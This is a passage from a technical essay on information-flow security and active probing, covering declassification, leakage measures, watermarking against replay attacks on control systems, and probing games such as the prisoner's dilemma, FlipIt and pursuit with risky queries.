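Strategic noninterference doesn't account for the possibility that probing ruins Low's own plan. It restricts what High does, but w can still contain anything Low might do, including such a probe. Both versions of the doors therefore get the same result. If High's goal is to keep Low out, both fail, because one of the doors always leads in. If High has no goal, both pass, because High can stay idle.

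### Listing what may leak

Declassification keeps noninterference as the default and adds a list of permitted releases. Jamroga and Tabatabaei say that research on declassification mostly concerns who may release what, when and where, while their test gives a reason for accepting a release. An owner could use the test to decide what to put on the list.

A policy might allow a program to reveal the last four digits of a card number. Relaxed noninterference represents this policy as a function that maps the card number i to i mod 10000, and Low may learn nothing about i beyond the result. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* restates such policies by comparing two kinds of attacker. The real attacker can read the program's public outputs, while the ideal attacker receives only the four digits at the start. The program satisfies the policy if every real attack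 is equivalent to an ideal one.

This resembles the comparison with an idealised system but is stricter, because two attacks count as equivalent only if they lead to the same trusted outputs and the same disclosures by the attacker. Even a useless disclosure therefore counts, whereas in Jamroga and Tabatabaei's test only whether the system achieves its goal matters.

One property from this family, robust declassification, requires that an active attacker, who interferes with a program, learn no more than one who only watches. The 2026 paper gives the example of a program that publishes u × s, where s is secret and the attacker can change u, which starts at zero. An attacker who only watches sees zero, while one who sets u to 1 learns s.

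Setting u to 1 is a probe, and Low can also probe in the doors example. If Low only watches, it sees "ready", but it can learn what High did by probing. Both versions would therefore violate a rule of this kind, although in version 2 Low fails to reach its goal if it finds out.

The paper also describes an attack that effective information security misses. In a badly written sealed-bid auction, Bob can set his bid to Alice's bid plus one without being able to read hers, and so win at the lowest possible price. Merging Bob's observations doesn't hinder him, because the attack doesn't use them. If such an auction were written as a transition system, Bob could win in both the real and the idealised version, so the auction would count as effectively information-secure. The 2026 paper detects the attack by comparing Bob with an ideal attacker who can choose only values he supplies himself.

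### Scoring leaks by what they gain the attacker

Blocking every leak is often impractical. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a login program, which reveals something about the right password whenever it rejects a wrong one. Quantitative methods are meant to show whether such a leak is small.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced g-leakage, a measure that depends on what the attacker wants. A gain function g(a, x) gives the attacker's benefit from guess or action a when the secret is x. It can reward an attacker for guessing part of the secret, a property of it or a value close to it, or for guessing the whole secret within several tries.

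The leakage is how much, on average, seeing the system's output raises the attacker's best expected gain. This is the value of information again, with the attacker as the decision-maker and g as the payoff.

Suppose the bank's customer has one of 1,000 equally likely names and the intruder gets one attempt to log in, so the intruder's chance of success is 0.1%. If the intruder learns that one name is wrong, the chance rises to 1/999, or about 0.1001%. If a blog narrows the names down to two, it rises to 50%. Effective information security treats both leaks as harmless, while g-leakage shows that the blog's leak is far more dangerous.

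These averages are useful for judging a system before it runs, but less so for deciding whether to stop a run that has already leaked something. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead when applied to a single run. In one example, a secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program's output reveals whether the secret is 00. If it isn't, the attacker has learned the first bit, but the secret's Shannon entropy rises from about 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the leakage appears negative.

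Soares and colleagues solve this by separating the attacker's beliefs from the best available evidence about the secret. The attacker's original guess would have been 00. Given what the run revealed, that guess has no chance of being right, while the new guess has a 50% chance, so the leakage is positive. This gives a quantitative way to look beyond the initial state, which effective information security does not provide.

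But g-leakage also leaves out what the attacker loses by probing. It uses the same gain function before and after the observation and treats the observation as free. Both versions of the doors produce the same displays with the same probabilities, so they have the same g-leakage. Setting all gains after the probe in version 2 to zero would make the leakage negative. The standard theory rules out negative leakage on average, just as Good's theorem rules out a negative expected value for free information.

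*Synthesis of State-Attack Strategies for Anonymity and Opacity Violation* (2025) limits how many active "state attacks" an intruder can make in a game against the system. The intruder wants to violate anonymity or opacity, so the information is itself the goal. The limit makes each attack scarce, but it doesn't model probes that damage a further plan.

Of the approaches compared here, only effective information security accounts for such damage, and it considers only whether success can still be guaranteed. For the doors, it is easy to combine its comparison with the probabilities from g-leakage by subtracting Low's best chance of success in the idealised system from its best chance in the real one. The table shows this difference for a 20% chance that High has armed, with at most one probe. Without information, Low succeeds 80% of the time by opening door A.

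| Probe | g-leakage | Low's best chance in the real system | Gain over the idealised system | Effectively information-secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and harmless (version 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | No |
| Exact, but locks the doors 10% of the time | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Right 85% of the time and harmless | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Exact, but always locks the doors (version 2) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |

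The combined measure gives zero for version 2, as Jamroga and Tabatabaei's test does, but it also registers the two probes that help Low without making success certain. It can't be negative, because Low can always ignore the probe. It requires an estimate of how often High arms, which an owner can probably make more accurately than a burglar.

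## Adding noise to a control system to expose an attacker

The operators of a chemical plant can't stop production whenever they wonder whether someone has tampered with it. But their controller can add a little random noise to every command and check whether the sensor readings respond. This probe runs all the time, so it always makes control slightly worse. Finding out still conflicts with achieving the goal, but the conflict is a matter of degree, and control engineers have formulas for how much the noise degrades control and how much it helps detect an attacker. The defender is now Low and the attacker is High, so Low wants information to flow.

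### The replay attack

In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensor readings while the plant runs normally. Later, the attacker sends the controller this recording in place of the live readings while feeding harmful commands to the plant. This requires access to the sensor and command channels, but no knowledge of how the plant works. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) notes that attacks on physical systems have received much more attention since 2010, when the Stuxnet malware hit uranium enrichment facilities in Iran.

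A typical controller has a detector that compares each sensor reading with a prediction from a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with noisy measurements. The residual is the reading minus the prediction. Disturbances and sensor errors make residuals vary even when the plant is working normally, so the common chi-squared detector squares the recent residuals, scales them by their normal variance, and raises an alarm only if their sum exceeds a threshold.

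A recording can pass this test even though it shows the plant responding to old commands, because the controller calculates its commands from the readings. When it receives the old readings again, its estimates and commands gradually return to the old ones, so the recording matches the commands the controller is now sending.

How quickly this happens depends on the matrix 𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC). A describes how the plant moves by itself, B how commands move it, and C what the sensors measure. L is the controller's gain, and K is the weight the filter gives to new readings. In a system with one variable, 𝒜 is a number. If it is 0.5, the gap between the current estimates and the old ones halves at every step, and less than a thousandth remains after ten steps.

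According to *Active Detection against Replay Attack* (Liu, Mo and Johansson), Mo and Sinopoli showed in 2009 that if 𝒜 is stable, meaning that such gaps shrink, the detection rate during a replay converges to the false-alarm rate. A detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of steps will eventually raise an alarm in 5% of steps during a replay too, so an alarm is no evidence of an attack.

If 𝒜 is unstable, the gap grows and the detection rate approaches 100%. An operator could therefore try to detect replays without noise by choosing gains that make 𝒜 unstable. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026), which studies nonlinear plants, argues against this because an attacker might then be able to destabilise the whole system just by replaying data, and because it is hard to find gains that make 𝒜 unstable during a replay but keep normal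 operation stable. The paper also notes that a stable system may raise an alarm right after the replay begins, while the gap is still large. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by waiting to start the replay until the live readings resemble the start of the recording.

### A secret random input

Mo and Sinopoli address this by adding a random number to each command. The controller knows the number, but the attacker doesn't. This noise is called a watermark, after the marks that identify the owner of an image or a film. It averages zero, so it doesn't push the plant in any one direction.

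The controller includes the watermark in its predictions, so the watermark doesn't change the residuals of a healthy plant. During a replay, however, the readings reflect the watermark from the time of the recording, not the current one.

*On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation for a plant whose sensors show its whole state. In normal operation, the residual is just the plant's random disturbance, which is unrelated to the watermark. During a replay, the residual also contains the old command minus the current one, multiplied by B. If B is 1 and the current watermark is +1, the controller predicts that the watermark will raise the next reading by 1. The recording doesn't show this rise, so the residual is 1 lower. The disturbances hide this effect in any single residual, but over many steps the residuals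 become visibly correlated with the watermark.

The watermark must not repeat. If it repeated every hour, a recording from exactly one hour earlier would contain the right response. Chen and colleagues therefore use either a chaotic signal or one that switches at random between two values.

Mo and Sinopoli also calculated what the watermark costs. They used the standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) measure of control cost, which is the long-run average of xᵀWx + uᵀVu. The first term penalises the plant for straying from its target, and the second penalises effort. A watermark with covariance Q adds

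tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q],

where S measures how much a disturbance to the state will cost later. With one variable and watermark variance q, this is (V + B²S)q. The part with V is the wasted effort, and the part with S is the cost of having moved the plant.

To measure the benefit, they calculated the average of the squared, scaled residuals. With m sensors, this average is m in normal operation and tends to m + 2tr(Cᵀ𝒫⁻¹CΣ) during a replay, where 𝒫 is the normal covariance of the residuals and Σ is the solution of Σ = 𝒜Σ𝒜ᵀ + BQBᵀ. Σ represents the combined effect of all the watermarks so far, since each one continues to influence the estimates for a while. The factor of 2 appears because the replayed readings contain the old watermark but not the current one.

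Both the cost and the rise in the residuals are proportional to Q.

### Detectability as information flow

Weerakkody and colleagues place the watermark in a general theory of attacks on control systems. In their model, the attacker can add inputs to some of the plant's actuators and sensor readings, and can base these inputs on everything it has observed so far. The defender sees only the readings and its own commands.

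They measure the flow of information from attacker to defender by the KL divergence. Let p be the probability density of the readings under attack and p₀ their density in normal operation. The divergence is

D(p‖p₀) = ∫ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)) dy.

The ratio p(y)/p₀(y) is how many times more likely the readings y are if there is an attack than if there is not. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio during an attack, so it measures the average strength of the evidence. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Weerakkody and colleagues divide the divergence by the number of readings to get the flow per step.

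This definition closely resembles noninterference, because it compares the readings with what they would have been if the attacker had done nothing, just as the purge deletes High's actions. In a system without randomness, the flow is zero if the readings are the same with and without the attack, and infinite if they differ. In a system with randomness, the flow is zero exactly when the attack satisfies probabilistic noninterference, in which case no detector can notice it.

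Weerakkody and colleagues contrast their measure, the KL divergence, with mutual information, which research on software security often uses. Mutual information measures how strongly two things are correlated, which is useful for questions of privacy, while the KL divergence measures how much the attacker's inputs change the readings. McLean's example of the log that predicts a file shows why this difference matters.

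Weerakkody and colleagues also use an earlier theorem to relate the flow to how quickly a detector's false-alarm probability can fall. Suppose the defender wants to catch at least 95% of attacks. If the flow is ε per step, the best detector can do this with a false-alarm probability that falls roughly as e^(−εk) after k steps. Under mild conditions, no detector can make it fall faster.

Weerakkody and colleagues prove that the residuals contain exactly as much information about an attack as the readings do. The residuals can be easier to analyse because they have a simple distribution when the plant is healthy. They also prove that the sum of the individual residuals' divergences never exceeds the total information flow.

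Without a watermark, the flow from a replay attack tends to zero if 𝒜 is stable, because the total divergence stays below a fixed bound however long the replay lasts, so the average per step vanishes. The initial mismatch provides some evidence, but a defender who misses it gains almost nothing by watching longer.

With a watermark, the long-run flow is at least

ε = ½ tr(𝒫⁻¹CΣCᵀ),

where Σ is the same matrix as before. This is proportional to the watermark's covariance, so the defender can make the flow as large as it likes if it accepts the cost.

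Even without a watermark, a system under replay violates noninterference in its original form, because some sequences of commands would produce readings that reveal the attack. An ordinary controller never sends those sequences, and the watermark makes the defender send them.

Weerakkody and colleagues tested the results in a simulation of a vehicle moving along a line. They chose a watermark that raised the control cost 40% above its optimal value, and ran the system 1,000 times for 200 steps each. During a replay, the average flow fell towards zero without the watermark but stayed above the lower bound with it. This confirms the theory for one plant and one strength of watermark. However, a 40% increase is large, and the operator would have to accept it throughout normal operation, since nobody knows when a replay will start.

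### A one-variable example

Suppose 𝒜 is 0.5, B and C are 1, the residuals have variance 2, and the watermark has variance 1. Then Σ = 0.25Σ + 1, so Σ = 4/3, and the flow is at least ½ × (4/3)/2 = 1/3 nat per step. On average, each reading multiplies the evidence for an attack by at least e^(1/3), about 1.4.

For a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the defender needs ε × k to reach ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. This takes 13.8/(1/3), or about 41 steps. The table shows how the results change with watermark strength. Its second column gives the chance of an alarm at each step during a replay, for a detector that tests one residual at a time and has a 5% false-alarm rate.

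| Watermark variance | Alarm rate during a replay | Guaranteed flow (nats per step) | Steps for a one-in-a-million false-alarm probability | Added cost (variance 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | never | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.17 | 83 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.33 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.67 | 21 | 2 |
| 4 | 44% | 1.33 | 10 | 4 |

Doubling the variance of the added noise halves the time needed to detect an attacker and doubles the loss in control performance. The alarm rate at a single step rises more slowly, so most of the benefit comes from combining evidence from many steps.

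The figure of 41 steps is only a rough guide. The bound leaves out the extra randomness that the old watermark adds to the recording. Including it raises the flow to at least 0.41 nats per step, which would reduce the time to about 34 steps. But the exponential formula describes long runs and ignores chance variation, so detection could also take longer. If a replay only shifted the residuals by known amounts that gave a flow of 1/3 nat per step, catching 95% of attacks at this false-alarm probability would take about 61 steps.

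### How much noise to add

A second example connects the cost and the delay. An object stays where it is unless a command or a disturbance of variance 1 moves it, and a perfect sensor shows its position. The cost at each step is the squared position plus the squared command. S satisfies S² = S + 1, so S is about 1.62, which is also the lowest possible average cost. Each unit of watermark variance adds 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 to that average.

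If the operator accepts a 40% increase in cost, as in the vehicle simulation, the watermark can have a variance of about 0.25. Because the sensor is perfect, 𝒜 is zero and the bound guarantees a flow of half the watermark variance, or 0.12 nats per step. Reaching a one-in-a-million false-alarm probability then takes about 112 steps, compared with about 447 for a 10% increase in cost.

The right amount of noise depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that one starts every M steps on average, and that each step before it is detected costs h. A watermark with variance q costs about 2.62qM between attacks, and the attack itself costs about 27.6h/q before the defender detects it. The sum is smallest when

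q = √(10.5h/M).

If attacks are a million steps apart and each undetected step carries a penalty of 1,000, the best noise variance is about 0.10. This raises the normal control cost by about 17% and lets the operator detect a replay in about 269 steps. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the best variance would be a tenth as large and detection would take ten times as long.

A more worried defender should be willing to harm its own plan more to find out whether there is an attacker, as with the damaging probe for the bold plan. The calculation assumes that the damage builds up steadily. If an attacker could wreck the plant in 50 steps, a watermark that needs 269 steps to expose the attack would hardly help, and the operator would have to choose between a much stronger watermark and none.

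### Choosing the noise well

The simplest way to reduce the loss of control performance is to put the noise where it most improves detection. Liu, Mo and colleagues' 2019 paper treats this as an optimisation problem, with a limit on the added loss. Maximising the KL divergence is difficult, so they maximise a simpler quantity that raises both an upper and a lower bound on it. The best watermark usually puts all its noise in a single direction. For example, if noise in a heater's commands improves detection more, for the same loss of performance, than noise in a valve's commands or in any combination of the two, the valve's commands should get none.

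This creates a problem when the operator doesn't know exactly how the plant works. Learning about the plant normally requires varying all its inputs, but the optimal watermark varies only one combination of them. Liu and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that learns about the plant and adjusts the watermark at the same time. The watermark approaches the optimal one slowly enough that the operator can still learn from variation in the other combinations. They prove that, with probability one, the estimates converge to the true values and the watermark converges to the optimal one. This is a form of dual control, except that the controller learns how to detect an attacker as well as how its commands affect the plant.

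Noise can also be correlated over time. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes watermarks whose value at one step depends partly on earlier values, which lets designers concentrate the noise at frequencies where it helps detection a lot but degrades control only slightly. The drawback is that each value of a strongly correlated watermark adds less new randomness.

Another method marks the sensor readings instead of the commands. A filter at the sensor alters each reading, and a matching filter at the controller restores it. A replayed reading carries old marks that the second filter can't remove properly. Since the watermark never reaches the plant, it doesn't worsen control when there is no attack. In the terms used for the doors, Low gets the information without the damage. But the sensor and controller must share secrets and stay synchronised, which Chen and colleagues count as a serious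 limitation. The method also can't expose an attacker who replaces a reading before the filter marks it.

### Adding noise only some of the time

Most of the performance loss comes from the long periods without an attack, so several groups have tried adding noise less often. One approach switches the watermark on and off on a fixed schedule. This reduces the average loss, but a replay that begins just after the noise stops goes unnoticed at least until the noise returns.

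Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) look for the policy that detects replay attacks fastest, given a limit on the average number of watermarked steps during normal operation. The best policy uses two thresholds on the probability that an attack is under way. The controller leaves the commands alone below the first threshold, adds watermark noise between the two, and raises the alarm above the second.

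In other designs, the controller's probability of adding noise depends on the latest residual. But a replay without a watermark produces normal residuals, which don't prompt the controller to add one. So even when the residuals are normal, the controller has to either add some noise or raise its estimated probability of an attack as time passes. Once it adds noise during a replay, the residuals grow and it can add more.

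*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of feedback in the controllers of industrial machine tools. It continually estimates the probability of a replay and uses reinforcement learning to set the watermark's strength. The reward combines control performance, energy use and detection, and a cap keeps the noise safe for the machine. The watermark stays weak during normal operation and grows stronger when the readings begin to look inconsistent.

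The researchers tested the learned watermarking policy on an emulator of a Siemens machine tool controller, a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring, and a real stepper motor. It detected replays faster and degraded control less than the methods they compared it with, which included watermarks of fixed strength and a method that adapted to the same kind of estimate without reinforcement learning. The second comparison is more informative, because it suggests that the learned policy adds something beyond responding to suspicion. However, engineers have to fit a model to data from normal operation before training the policy, and tune the system for each process.

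### Nonlinear plants and cautious operators

The formulas for performance loss and detection assume a linear plant. In a nonlinear plant, a watermark's effect depends on the state, which makes exact calculation much harder. Chen and colleagues use two bounds instead. The first is a lower bound on how much a difference between the old and current watermarks changes the controller's predictions, and the second is an upper bound on how much the watermark changes the plant's output. They maximise the first while keeping the second below a limit. Their method can redesign the controller and the filter along with the watermark.

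They simulated a single-link robot arm, with 1,000 runs for each case. The limit in the table is their bound on the watermark's effect, so a limit of 4 is looser than a limit of 1.

| Watermark | Limit | Detected before redesign | Average delay | Detected after redesign | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 1 | 87.4% | 10.28 s | 97.3% | 8.34 s |
| Chaotic | 4 | 100% | 3.79 s | 100% | 1.92 s |
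| Random switching | 1 | 69.5% | 13.15 s | 99.6% | 6.01 s |
| Random switching | 4 | 100% | 1.22 s | 100% | 0.66 s |

Without a watermark, the detector missed the replay. The redesign helped most for the switching signal under the strict limit, where the share of replays missed fell from 30.5% to 0.4%. How much a probe worsens control therefore depends partly on the plan it disturbs, and an operator who can change the plan may get the same information with less loss of performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the older exact calculations can give better results than their bounds.

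Jang's paper deals with operators who give bad outcomes more weight than a simple average would. Risk-sensitive control minimises (1/θ) log E[e^(θL)], where L is the total cost and a larger θ gives more weight to high-cost runs. The best controller for this objective normally depends on how much noise there is, so an engineer comparing ten watermarks might have to design ten controllers. Jang proves that if the cost counts the commands actually sent, including the watermark, the best gain stays the same for all of them and only the cost changes.

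With one variable, the added cost per step is

−(1/2θ) ln(1 − 2θhq),

where q is the watermark variance and h is a number that Jang's equations give for each step. As θ approaches zero, this becomes hq, the usual cost that is proportional to the variance. If hq is 1, the added cost is about 1.12 at θ = 0.1 and 1.39 at θ = 0.25, and it becomes infinite as θ approaches 0.5. Doubling the variance at θ = 0.1, with h unchanged, raises the cost from 1.12 to 2.55. For a cautious operator, then, halving the detection time more than doubles the price. Jang's result makes this price easy to calculate but doesn't reduce it.

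### Attacks that no input can reveal

A watermark exposes a replay because the recorded readings don't respond to the new noise. An attacker whose false readings still respond to it can avoid detection altogether. For example, an attacker could push an object 1 metre to the right and subtract 1 metre from every later reading of its position. If the controller then adds a watermark that moves the object by 0.3 metres, the reading changes by 0.3 metres, as expected. Every command the controller could send produces the correct change in the readings, but the object remains 1 metre to the right of its reported position.

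Weerakkody and colleagues characterise such attacks for linear systems, where the effects of the attacker's and defender's inputs add together. If the attacker's inputs have no net effect on the readings when the defender does nothing, they have none whatever the defender does. The information flow is then zero for every control policy, so no watermark can reveal the attack.

Such an attack exists unless the system is left invertible, which means roughly that different attacks always produce different readings. If the number of independent actuator inputs the attacker controls, plus the number of sensors the attacker can alter, exceeds the total number of sensors, then some attack leaves no trace. The example meets this condition because the attacker controls one input and the only sensor. A second position sensor that the attacker can't reach would reveal the attack, because the two readings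 would disagree.

Other attacks fall between these and replays because they leave a trace that the watermark doesn't strengthen. For example, an attacker might add false data to the live readings following a plan fixed in advance. Weerakkody and colleagues show that the flow is then half the average squared shift in the scaled residuals. The defender's commands don't appear in the formula. If the attacker shifts each residual by a tenth of its normal standard deviation, the flow is 0.005 nats per step, and the defender needs almost 2,800 steps to reach a one-in-a-million false-alarm probability, with or without a watermark.

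The remedy in these cases is to change the system. Engineers can add sensors, protect the channels that matter most, or look for evidence elsewhere. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, report that detectors that compare the plant's inputs with what the control rule prescribes are more capable than those based on the residuals of the readings.

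Attackers usually need an accurate model of the plant to hide their effect perfectly. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues therefore propose, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, that defenders use whatever freedom they have in the design, for example by changing the plant's behaviour in a way the attacker doesn't know about. Suppose the operator secretly adds a spring that returns the object a tenth of the way to its starting point at each step. One step after the push, the object is 0.9 metres out of place, but the attacker still subtracts 1 metre. The reading then differs by 0.1 metres from what the operator expects, and the difference grows as the object moves back. The spring also changes the effect of the controller's own commands, so the operator has to check that the plant still does its job.

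## When the opponent notices the probe

A watermark works only while it stays secret, because an attacker who knew the noise could add the right response to the false readings. The door example is similarly limited, since nothing High does after Low moves makes any difference. But many opponents can notice a probe in time to respond. The probe can then ruin the agent's plan without locking any doors, because the opponent changes its behavior.

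### A partner who may never forgive

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the game goes on forever with a discount factor of 0.9, so a payoff in the next round counts 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now.

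The agent knows that its partner is either a pushover, who always cooperates, or a punisher, who cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. The two behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting.

Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 against either partner. If the agent defects and the partner is a pushover, the agent can keep defecting, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Against a punisher, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14. If q is the probability of a punisher, probing is worth 50 − 36q on average. This is more than 30 only if q is below 5/9. Above that, the agent does better to cooperate throughout, even though it never learns which kind of partner it has.

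This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only when observing leaves the agent's options as good as they were. The defection removes the option of lasting cooperation with a punisher.

For a general discount factor δ, probing is worthwhile if q < 1/(2δ). An agent with δ below 0.5 should always probe, because it gives little weight to the punishment. The threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient, but never below one half. The more likely a punisher is, the less reason the agent has to test for one, so worry about the opponent has the opposite effect from the one it had with the bold plan.

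In this example, the agent doesn't need to know which kind of partner it faces. Once it has defected, it should keep defecting against either one, so all of its gain comes from exploiting the pushover. Knowing matters more if the second kind of partner can forgive. Suppose the punisher is replaced by a partner playing tit for tat, which copies whatever the agent did in the previous round and so lets the agent restore cooperation after defecting. The agent can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second while it watches the partner's response, and then choose between defecting and cooperating for good. This is worth 5 + 2.7 + 40.5 = 48.2 against a pushover and 5 + 0 + 24.3 = 29.3 against tit for tat. Compared with always cooperating, the probe now risks only 0.7 to gain 18.2, so it is worthwhile unless tit for tat is more than about 96% likely.

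### Exploring with several models of the opponent

*Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) describes an agent that learns a model of its rival and explores the rival's behaviour to exploit what it finds in later encounters. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this agent did better than agents that didn't adapt and agents that used reinforcement learning, and exploration significantly improved its results.

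An agent with a single model of its opponent cannot represent the danger in the example. It expects no punishment if it believes its partner is a pushover, and it sees nothing to gain from a test if it believes its partner is a punisher. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, therefore give the agent a mixed opponent model, which is a set of possible strategies with a probability for each. The agent values each action by its long-run contribution to both expected payoff and knowledge of the opponent. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding an almost optimal way to explore against a given mixture.

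For the pushover and the punisher, this kind of lookahead gives the calculation above. If a punisher is 50% likely, defecting is worth 32 and the agent should try it. At 60%, defecting is worth only 28.4 and the agent should cooperate. An agent that looked just one round ahead would compare 5 with 3 and defect in both cases. Carmel and Markovitch report that their lookahead method beat other exploration methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That result supports the approach, but it comes from only one game, in which careless exploration is obviously dangerous.

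The mixture is harder to get right. Carmel and Markovitch give a method for learning one that is consistent with the opponent's past behaviour. But a long history of mutual cooperation is equally consistent with a pushover and a punisher, so it can't show how likely each is. Whether q is above or below 5/9 then depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that meets many partners from the same population can sacrifice its relationship with a few of them to learn how common punishers are, but an agent with a single partner can't.

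### Paying to find out who is in control

Computer intrusions often last a long time, and each side may be wrong about who has control. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button always gives the player control, and the player's light flashes if the other player had control until then. Each press lowers the player's score, and neither player can see when the other presses.

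A player's payoff is the long-run fraction of time in control, minus the average cost of moving:

βᵢ = γᵢ − kᵢαᵢ.

Here γᵢ is player i's share of the time, αᵢ is the number of moves per unit of time, and kᵢ is the cost of a move, measured in control time. If cleaning a server is as bad as losing control of it for a day, k is 1 when time is in days.

The simplest strategy is to move at regular intervals after a random start. Suppose the defender moves at rate α₀ and the attacker at rate α₁, with α₀ ≥ α₁. The attacker moves between two consecutive defender moves with probability α₁/α₀, and then keeps control for half the interval on average. The attacker therefore has control for a fraction α₁/(2α₀) of the time. If the defender cleans the server every day and the attacker breaks in every four days, the attacker has control an eighth of the time.

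van Dijk and colleagues work out the equilibrium of this game, where neither player can gain by changing only their own rate. If the defender's moves are cheaper, the rates are

α₀ = 1/(2k₁) and α₁ = k₀/(2k₁²).

With move costs of 1 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, the defender moves every 3 days and the attacker every 4.5 days. The defender has control two thirds of the time and gets a payoff of 1/3 after move costs. The attacker has control the other third of the time, but its move costs cancel that gain, so its payoff is 0. In equilibrium, the player with the higher move cost always gets 0, and if the costs are equal, both players get 0.

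A defender who moves at a rate above 1/(2k₁) makes attacking unprofitable, because the attacker can't keep control long enough to recover the cost of a move. In the example, moving slightly more than once every 3 days would drive the attacker out and raise the defender's payoff from 1/3 to almost 2/3. This isn't an equilibrium, because once the attacker has gone, the defender would do better to stop moving, and the attacker could then return. To keep the attacker out, the defender has to keep moving even though it finds no attacker.

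When neither player gets feedback, moving at regular intervals is the best of the strategies that draw the gaps between moves independently from a fixed distribution. But an attacker who finds out when the defender last moved can exploit the regularity. If the defender cleans the server every Monday morning, the attacker can break in every Monday afternoon and keep control for most of the week. The defender can instead make the gaps exponentially distributed, so that knowing the time since the last move doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best response is then to move at regular intervals and ignore the feedback. In experiments, van Dijk and colleagues got better results for the defender by adding a fixed delay before each random gap.

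### Checking without moving

A move in FlipIt reveals who had control, but it is not a pure probe, because pressing the button also takes control back if the opponent had it. Players in the periodic game press the button at the same times whatever the light shows.

van Dijk and colleagues point out that some situations do include a separate probe. An attacker who has stolen a password can find out whether the owner has changed it by trying to log in. The owner has no equivalent, since resetting a password doesn't show whether anyone had stolen it. So the attacker can look before acting, while the defender has to act without looking.

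Pham and Cid (2012), in *Are We Compromised?*, extend the game with a check that only shows who has control. A player checks at regular intervals and moves only after finding that the opponent has taken over. Let u be the cost of a check and k the cost of a move. A player never does worse by checking first if u is at most k/4, and never gains by checking first if u is at least k. In between, checking first is better if the opponent's rate is at most

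2(√k − √u)²/k².

If a move costs 1 and a check costs 0.5, this limit is about 0.17 attacks per day, or one every 5.8 days. Against a faster attacker, a defender who checked would usually find that the attacker had taken over, so it makes more sense to clean the server without checking first.

Inexpensive checks can help a lot. Suppose cleaning a server costs 1, checking it costs 0.1, and an attacker breaks in every ten days. A defender who cleans without checking should do so about every 4.5 days, for a payoff of 0.55. Checking about every 1.4 days, and cleaning only when the server is compromised, raises the payoff to 0.76. The frequent checks reduce the time the attacker has control, and the defender avoids the cost of unnecessary cleaning.

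Pham and Cid prove that if both players check first, the game has no equilibrium in which each settles on a fixed rate. Each player's cost of moving then depends on how often the other moves, so whenever one changes their rate, the other has a reason to change too. Pham and Cid conclude that defenders should keep watching how often attacks occur and adjust their own schedule.

Checks in this model are silent, and the player loses only the fee. *FlipThem* describes a variant by Laszka and colleagues in which the attacker can see the defender's moves and attacks take time to succeed. A visible move can still be worth making if it also restores control, but a visible check doesn't restore control, and it gives the opponent a chance to prepare before the defender has done anything useful.

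### Asking where the evader is

A submarine that uses active sonar can locate its target, but the target can hear the sonar. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2026) studies this tradeoff in a pursuit game on a two-dimensional map. The pursuer normally can't see the evader. At any time step, the pursuer can ask for the evader's position, but the evader then learns the pursuer's position too, and shoots.

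The shot hits with probability 2^(−r/rₑ), where r is the distance between the two players and rₑ is the distance at which half of all shots hit. A quarter of shots hit at twice that distance, and an eighth at three times. Asking is therefore riskiest when the pursuer is close, which is also when an exact position would most help it catch the evader. The game ends when the pursuer catches the evader, when a shot hits the pursuer, or when time runs out.

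Huang and Zhu solved a simpler game of this kind in 2021. In their game, the players' interests are exactly opposed and exposure can't get the pursuer killed. The best policy is to look at regular intervals and hide in between. La Gatta and colleagues drop these assumptions. They can then no longer find an exact solution, so they train both players by reinforcement learning. In their 2025 version, a query shows both sides the exact positions, while the 2026 version adds noise.

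La Gatta and colleagues' pursuer, SHADOW, has one component that steers, one that decides when to query, and one that predicts where the evader has gone since the last query. The third also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. They trained each method for 20,000 games and tested it on 500 more. The table shows the results against an evader that SHADOW also controls.

| How the pursuer decides when to ask | Catches the evader | Gets shot | Runs out of time |
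|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| At random, less often when a hit is likely | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Every 5 steps | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
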